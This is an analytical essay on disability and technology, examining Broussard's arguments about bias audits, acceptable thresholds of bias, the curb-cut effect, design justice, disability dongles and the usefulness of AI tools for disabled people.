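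An auditor who wants to compare disabled and non-disabled customers seems to need a list of who is disabled, but such a list is dangerous. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability rights scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) that disabled people are often easy to identify in a dataset, even after names are removed, because their circumstances are unusual. She defends their right not to disclose their disability and doubts that collecting more data would correct the bias. Employers could also misuse the information. Whittaker and colleagues report that HireVue held a patent on a system for identifying disabled people from their speech and mannerisms.

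An audit doesn't need the customers' medical details. The bank could pay 100 volunteers with various facial differences to try the login. If the login rejected 40 of them, the true rejection rate for people like them would probably be between 30 and 50 per cent, which is precise enough to show a serious fault. For software that reads text, auditors can use invented applicants, as Wang and colleagues did, so nobody has to disclose anything.

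Disabled people can also help design the test. For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) at Microsoft worked with disabled people to define twelve kinds of harm and write 175 prompts for language models. Four evaluators with experience of disability then judged 525 responses. Kim and colleagues found that harm varied sharply with the type of disability, and that standard safety tests caught blatant failures but missed subtler ones. Four evaluators can't represent every disability, but they can notice harms that a general test would miss.

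These methods find only the problems somebody thought to look for. To find others, the bank could track failures instead of disabilities. It already knows which accounts have repeated failed logins, and could offer those customers another way to log in and ask what went wrong. Broussard mentions a similar idea from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants to reward people for reporting harmful systems, as technology companies do for security flaws. Relying on complaints would still leave out customers who gave up and changed banks.

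Auditors also need to report their findings in a way that doesn't hide small groups. Treviranus's Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends publishing a system's accuracy for the worst-served group beside its average. For the invented bank, that would mean publishing the 60 per cent figure beside the average of 98.8 per cent. The centre warns that such breakdowns are not enough on their own, because they rely on the same kind of statistics that miss unusual people.

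### How much bias is acceptable?

Broussard thinks audits should permanently rule out some systems. She makes this argument in response to Achuta Kadambi, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote about biased medical devices in the journal *Science* in 2021. Kadambi distinguished bias in a device's physical workings, in its software or data, and in how doctors interpret its results. Broussard finds these distinctions useful, but objects to Kadambi's recommendation to set an acceptable threshold of bias. She wants to "normalize not using technology when the technology is impossible to make fair".

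Broussard complains that Kadambi presents the idea of an acceptable level as a fact rather than an argument. This seems a little unfair, because the article's closing passage, which UMBC reproduces, lists the acceptable trade-off between performance and fairness among several open questions. But asking that question assumes that some trade-off is acceptable, and Broussard is entitled to challenge that.

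She also writes that the idea is popular among computer scientists but not among the people affected. Kadambi is a computer scientist and also one of the people affected. In Scientific American's *Fixing Medical Devices That Are Biased against Race or Gender* (2021), he said that automatic soap dispensers sometimes don't work for him because he is fairly dark-skinned, and that he once had to ask a lighter-skinned traveller to turn on an airport tap for him.

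The best argument for Kadambi's approach is that imperfect devices save lives. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. That is a serious fault, but if hospitals had stopped using them during the pandemic, Black patients would have lost a warning that often works. Kadambi proposes that researchers publish a "fairness statement" showing how well a new device performs for different groups, which would give engineers a reason to improve it.

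Making a system fairer can make it less accurate. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in 2022 that narrowing the gaps between groups worsened the performance of models that predict outcomes such as deaths in hospital. This doesn't always happen. Craven (2021), in *How to reduce bias, improve fairness in medical devices*, gives Kadambi's example of software that reads chest X-rays, which improved for both sexes when half the training images came from women. A developer who says that fairness would reduce accuracy too much should therefore have to show it.

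Broussard's best argument is about who sets the threshold. The bank's managers could decide that 98 per cent is acceptable, and the login would pass while locking out 200 people who had no part in the decision. Once a company has met its threshold, it has little reason to do more. Broussard also points out that organisations are reluctant to abandon software on which they have spent millions. They will probably never reject it unless they decide beforehand that they may.

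Her rule is hard to apply as it stands, because engineers can nearly always claim that the next version will be fair. It also doesn't compare the algorithm with the people who would otherwise decide. If an employer rejects a language model because it picks disabled applicants 6 per cent less often, the people who choose instead may do considerably worse. On the other hand, a disabled applicant whom one prejudiced manager turns down can try another firm. Wang and colleagues point out that if many employers use similar models, the applicant could face the same penalty at all of them.

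Refusal could deprive disabled people of tools they want. Maitreya Shah, a researcher who uses the apps Be My AI and Seeing AI to describe images and surroundings, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people* (2024) that blind people were closely involved in developing both. By contrast, he says, nobody asks autistic people whether they want technology for diagnosing autism. An app that describes some homes better than others is unfair in Bennett and Keyes's sense, but withdrawing it would leave all its blind users worse off.

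Broussard's rule makes more sense for systems that organisations impose on people than for tools that people choose. A blind person can stop using an app that keeps misdescribing her kitchen, but a job applicant may never find out that software judged her interview. Broussard takes a similar view of face recognition, which she accepts for unlocking a phone but not for policing, because she thinks its risk depends on its use.

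## Does accessible design help everyone, and does it need newer technology?

Broussard's case for accessible design begins with the curb-cut effect. She told The Good Robot that ramps meant for wheelchair users also help people with pushchairs, delivery trolleys and bicycles, and concluded, "When you design for accessibility, everybody benefits." In a passage on Goodreads, she traces closed captions, audiobooks, the typewriter, voice assistants, text messages, remote controls and kitchen tools with wide rubber grips to designs for disabled people. She also quotes Elise Roy, a Deaf designer, who advises people to design for disability first because the results are often better than designs for the norm.

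Some of the examples on the list are sound. According to Blake Reid's chapter in *Feminist Cyberlaw* (2024), closed captions were meant for deaf viewers and are now also useful in noisy bars and quiet hospitals. Betsey Farber, who had arthritis, came up with some of OXO's easy-grip kitchen tools to make her own cooking easier, though her husband got most of the credit. The typewriter is a more doubtful example. Inventors built some early writing machines for blind people, but the American model that first sold widely, in the 1870s, grew out of a machine for numbering pages.

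The list also contains only successes. It shows that accessible designs sometimes spread, but finding out how often would require also counting the designs that never helped anyone else.

### The history of the kerb ramp

On the podcast, Broussard said the ADA required kerb ramps in the 1970s, but Congress did not pass the law until 1990. She may have been thinking of the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973, which Corada's *§27.75 Federal Highway Administration* (1979) gives as the basis for requiring ramps at crossings built with federal money.

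The ramps are older than either law. In 1945 Jack Fisher, a lawyer injured in a jeep accident during his military service, persuaded Kalamazoo, Michigan, to build some with handrails. Kalamazoo Public Library's *Curb Cuts Come to Kalamazoo* quotes his later argument that the ramps let disabled people get to work unaided, which benefited "the community at large as well". This differs from Broussard's argument about pushchairs because, in his view, the community gains from having disabled people in it, even if nobody else uses the ramps.

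The best-known ramps are in Berkeley, California, where disabled students are said to have gone out at night to smash kerbs and pour their own concrete. Eric Dibner, who worked as an attendant for disabled students there, says in 99% Invisible's *Curb Cuts* that this story is "a little bit exaggerated". They mixed a bag or two of concrete and improved a few corners. Most of the progress came through the city council, which voted unanimously in 1971 to build ramps at fifteen corners immediately.

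Berkeley's first ramps also caused problems. Williamson, in *How A California City's Sidewalks Were Redesigned for Wheelchairs*, explains that they were wide and flat, without the sharp kerb that blind pedestrians had relied on to know where the street began. The ramps' diagonal position could also send wheelchair users into the path of turning cars. Disabled residents then mapped more than a hundred sites for new ramps and proposed a steeper, sharper design, set outside the main crossing. This design was harder to use in a wheelchair but safer for blind people. American standards now also require small raised domes on the ramps, which pedestrians can feel underfoot as a warning to stop.

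So Broussard's main example of a design that helps everybody at first endangered some disabled people.

### From "some" to "everybody"

Other access needs conflict too. A user-experience researcher gives several examples in *Not Every Accommodation is a Curb Cut Effect*. Louder public announcements help people who are hard of hearing but may be unbearable for someone with sensitive ears. A professor who had difficulty taking in written information removed all the words from his slides, which was bad for students who learn best by reading.

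Some features that help disabled people don't benefit everybody but are still clearly worth having. A reserved parking space might add twenty seconds to one driver's walk and save another driver five minutes of painful limping. Braille on a door sign neither helps nor bothers sighted people.

If general benefit is the reason for making things accessible, there is little reason to provide a disabled parking space. Reid argues that institutions which rely on the curb-cut effect tend to serve disabled people only as far as their needs match other people's. A parent with a pushchair needs a slope that isn't too steep or cracked. A wheelchair user also needs the bottom of the ramp to meet the road without a lip or gap, and few other people will complain if it doesn't.

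Captions had a similar history. For years American television captions had errors, long delays and missing passages, and the federal regulator adopted quality standards only in 2014. Someone glancing at a muted television in a bar can put up with a garbled line, but a deaf viewer loses part of the programme, so hearing viewers' support could easily run out before the captions were good enough for deaf viewers. Reid doesn't show that enthusiasm for the curb-cut effect delayed the standards, though, and broadcasters' costs may explain much of the delay.

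His most telling example is remote work. Disabled employees needed it before the pandemic and often asked for it, but courts were sceptical. Employers then adopted remote work for everyone, commentators praised it as good for disabled people, and executives later began calling staff back to the office.

Defenders of the curb-cut effect can reply that the argument works. When Congress passed a law on television caption decoders in 1990, it cited the fact that captions could help children learning to read and immigrants learning English. Petrick (2019), in *Curb Cuts and Computers*, describes how disability advocates in the 1980s compared computers with pavements to challenge assumptions about who would use them. Wider demand can also make a product cheaper. The researcher on accommodations cites a woman who paid almost $400 for a weighted blanket, which some autistic people find calming, years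 before Target sold one for $79.99. But Reid reports that some clothing designed for disabled people became too expensive for them once big brands took it up.

The defenders are right that campaigners would be foolish to give up a persuasive argument. Wider benefits can be the deciding reason to build a feature that is expensive and that few disabled people need. But accessibility shouldn't depend on those benefits, because deaf customers still need captions even if hardly anyone else uses them.

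### Accessible to machines

Zong and Elavsky (2026), in *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, describe a trend "closer to the inverse" of the curb-cut effect. Website developers have begun to offer AI systems simplified text versions of their pages, often through a convention called llms.txt. Blind people have asked for clear, structured text for decades with little success, but developers are now providing something like it because AI companies want it.

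The new versions may not help blind people much. Screen reader users move around a page by jumping between headings, sections and descriptive links, and they need written descriptions of the images. Zong and Elavsky say that llms.txt flattens all this into plain text. That is slightly too harsh, since the convention marks headings and links with typed symbols, but a screen reader generally won't let users jump between headings marked this way. Zong and Elavsky also worry that developers will have less reason to describe images as AI systems get better at reading them directly.

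Zong and Elavsky call the wider pattern, in which disabled people fight for infrastructure and automated systems then take it over, the "ramping automation effect". Their best example is delivery robots, which use kerb ramps and sometimes block them. Their example of road markings is weaker. They argue that the makers of self-driving cars did much to bring about better markings in the United States, but drivers in general had needed those, so the example has little to do with disability.

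More hopefully, if a blind person has an AI assistant that can use websites, a page the assistant can read may become partly usable for her. Zong and Elavsky accept that the interests of AI companies and disabled people can coincide, but they want accessibility experts to help set the new standards. This seems sensible, because proper headings and image descriptions are easier to add before a format becomes established.

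### Why Broussard turns to design justice

Universal design turns the curb-cut effect into a rule that each thing should be usable by as many people as possible. Ronald Mace, a disabled architect, coined the term in 1985. He wanted buildings to be accessible from the start, so that disabled people would not have to ask for alterations later.

In *Building Access*, Hamraie (2017) traces how disability then dropped out of universal design. In 1997 Mace's centre in North Carolina published seven principles, including "flexibility in use" and "low physical effort". None of the seven mentions disabled people. Supporters increasingly presented universal design as simply good design for everyone. Hamraie asks who counts as "everyone", and how designers would know. A designer who tries to picture everyone can easily end up picturing people like herself, which is how Broussard explained the soap dispenser.

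Broussard takes up this criticism by quoting Sasha Costanza-Chock, who argues in *Design Justice* that universalist design can "erase certain groups of people", especially those who face several disadvantages at once. For example, a Deaf immigrant who signs but reads little English may get almost nothing from captions, although a company could fairly say that captions help both deaf people and immigrants. According to getAbstract's summary, Broussard also draws on Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* for the view that people from marginalised communities should lead design projects.

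This is slightly in tension with "everybody benefits". One way to reconcile the two is to follow Roy's advice that designers begin with disabled people. Others may benefit afterwards, but the design doesn't have to start from an imaginary average person.

If disabled people led a project, they would change it most at the beginning. Suppose a company has decided to make a navigation device for blind people and invites some of them to test it. They can say that the strap is uncomfortable, but they can't choose to spend the money on audible traffic signals instead. If blind people led the project, they could choose the problem, control the budget and stop the work if it was going badly. They would also be paid and credited, unlike Farber.

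Berkeley's second set of ramps shows what leadership by disabled people can achieve. But disabled leaders won't automatically know what people with other disabilities need, and the compromise in Berkeley depended on somebody noticing the blind pedestrians' problem. A project led by disabled people still has to test its work with a wide range of users.

### The vibrating shoe and the white cane

Broussard calls technology "a crucial component of accessibility" but adds that more cutting-edge technology "is not necessarily the answer". Disabled critics of technology have given this modest claim plenty of support.

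Liz Jackson, a disabled design critic, coined "disability dongle" in 2019 as a joke about inventions that win praise and prizes even though disabled people have good reasons to object to them. In CASTAC's *Disability Dongle* (2022), Jackson, Haagaard and Williams discuss Lechal, a vibrating shoe that an engineer began developing at a workshop in India in 2011. On its website, the company treated it as a problem that the white cane had "changed little in more than 100 years". Jackson and her colleagues reply that blind people have kept the cane because it is reliable and fairly cheap, and does what they need.

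Amazon reviews of Lechal, a vibrating shoe, averaged 2.5 stars out of five after the critics excluded unverified ratings, and one reviewer could not get the navigation to work at all. Meanwhile, students in Texas got press coverage for inventing their own vibrating shoe, which one of them demonstrated while blindfolded.

A handful of Amazon reviews is weak evidence, and the cane's long use doesn't prove that nobody can improve on it. The comparison isn't quite fair either, because people use a cane to find the step in front of them, while Lechal was meant to give directions, which a cane can't do. The company was wrong to present the shoe as an improvement on the cane. It might have found a better use for vibration by asking blind people which parts of a journey gave them trouble.

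The criticism is less convincing for newer shoes such as Innomake, a €3,200 Austrian system that detects obstacles. One of its co-founders has a visual impairment, and its makers say disabled people took part at every stage. Jackson and colleagues still object that designers choose which disabled people to consult and what to ask them. That is a real danger, but a visually impaired co-founder should count in the product's favour. A better test would be whether blind people buy the shoes and keep wearing them.

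### Technoableism

Ashley Shew, an amputee who writes about technology and disability, coined the related term technoableism. In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, she defines it as a belief in the power of technology that treats eliminating disability as a good thing to strive for. People often express it in the language of empowerment. Shew uses a prosthetic leg and has no objection to such devices, but she objects to the idea that disabled people need fixing before they are worthy, and to engineers who design artificial hands without ever talking to anyone who has lost a hand.

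Broussard tells a story about her friend Jill, a wheelchair user who had a van with a lift. A football fan parked in the marked space beside the van, so Jill couldn't reach the door or unfold the lift. The managers of her apartment building told her to call the police, and the police told her to call the managers. She missed the event she was going to. The van worked well, and a more advanced one would not have helped, because Jill needed someone to have the car towed.

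Technochauvinism explains why someone might prefer a clever van to a tow truck. Jackson's term adds that useless inventions keep appearing because students and companies get prizes and press coverage for them, often before any disabled person has used one. Shew's term concerns whether the goal is right, even when the technology works. Researchers at Stanford explored using Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, to teach autistic children to make eye contact. A technochauvinist could answer most of Broussard's complaints by building a better version, but Shew's complaint would remain, because the child may not need to make eye contact.

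### Does AI change the answer?

AI is a harder test of Broussard's claim than a vibrating shoe, because AI tools can now describe photographs, caption live speech and operate software for users. Not all of these tools are disability dongles. Maitreya Shah pointed out that blind people helped develop Be My AI and Seeing AI.

These tools can also do things that older ones could not. Reid cites a complaint that audio description, the spoken account of what is on screen, often leaves out characters' race unless the describer thinks it matters to the plot. A blind viewer can't question a recorded description, but she can ask an AI tool what someone looks like and then ask about something else, without waiting for a sighted person to be free.

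How far a blind person can rely on an app that reads labels depends on how often it is wrong and whether they can tell. If the app reads 98 per cent of labels correctly, someone who uses it on ten labels a day will get a wrong answer about every five days. A sighted person would usually notice, but a blind person may have no way to tell a plausible mistake from a correct answer. A mistake about a tin of soup hardly matters, but for medicine they would want a second way to check, such as a braille label or a pharmacist.

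Automatic captions have the same problem. When someone speaks 150 words a minute, software that gets 95 per cent of them right makes seven or eight mistakes a minute. Most may be harmless, but a missing "not" in a doctor's instructions could be dangerous. Richard Dahan, the Deaf Apple employee, asked for an interpreter, so even perfect captions would not have met his request.

AI that operates software may matter most. If a button on a shop's website has no label, a screen reader can't tell a blind customer what it does, but an AI system that can interpret the screen may be able to press it for her. She could buy something today instead of waiting years for a lawsuit. But she has to trust the system with her account and her money, and she may find it hard to check what it has bought.

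The state of the web supports Broussard's caution. Zong and Elavsky cite a 2026 study that found accessibility flaws in more than 95 per cent of the million most popular pages, so several years of rapid progress in AI have not removed even the faults that are easy to fix. Blind customers have good reason to use AI to get round an unlabelled button on a shop's website, but the shop should still label it, because that would help every screen reader user, including those who can't afford an AI assistant or don't want one.
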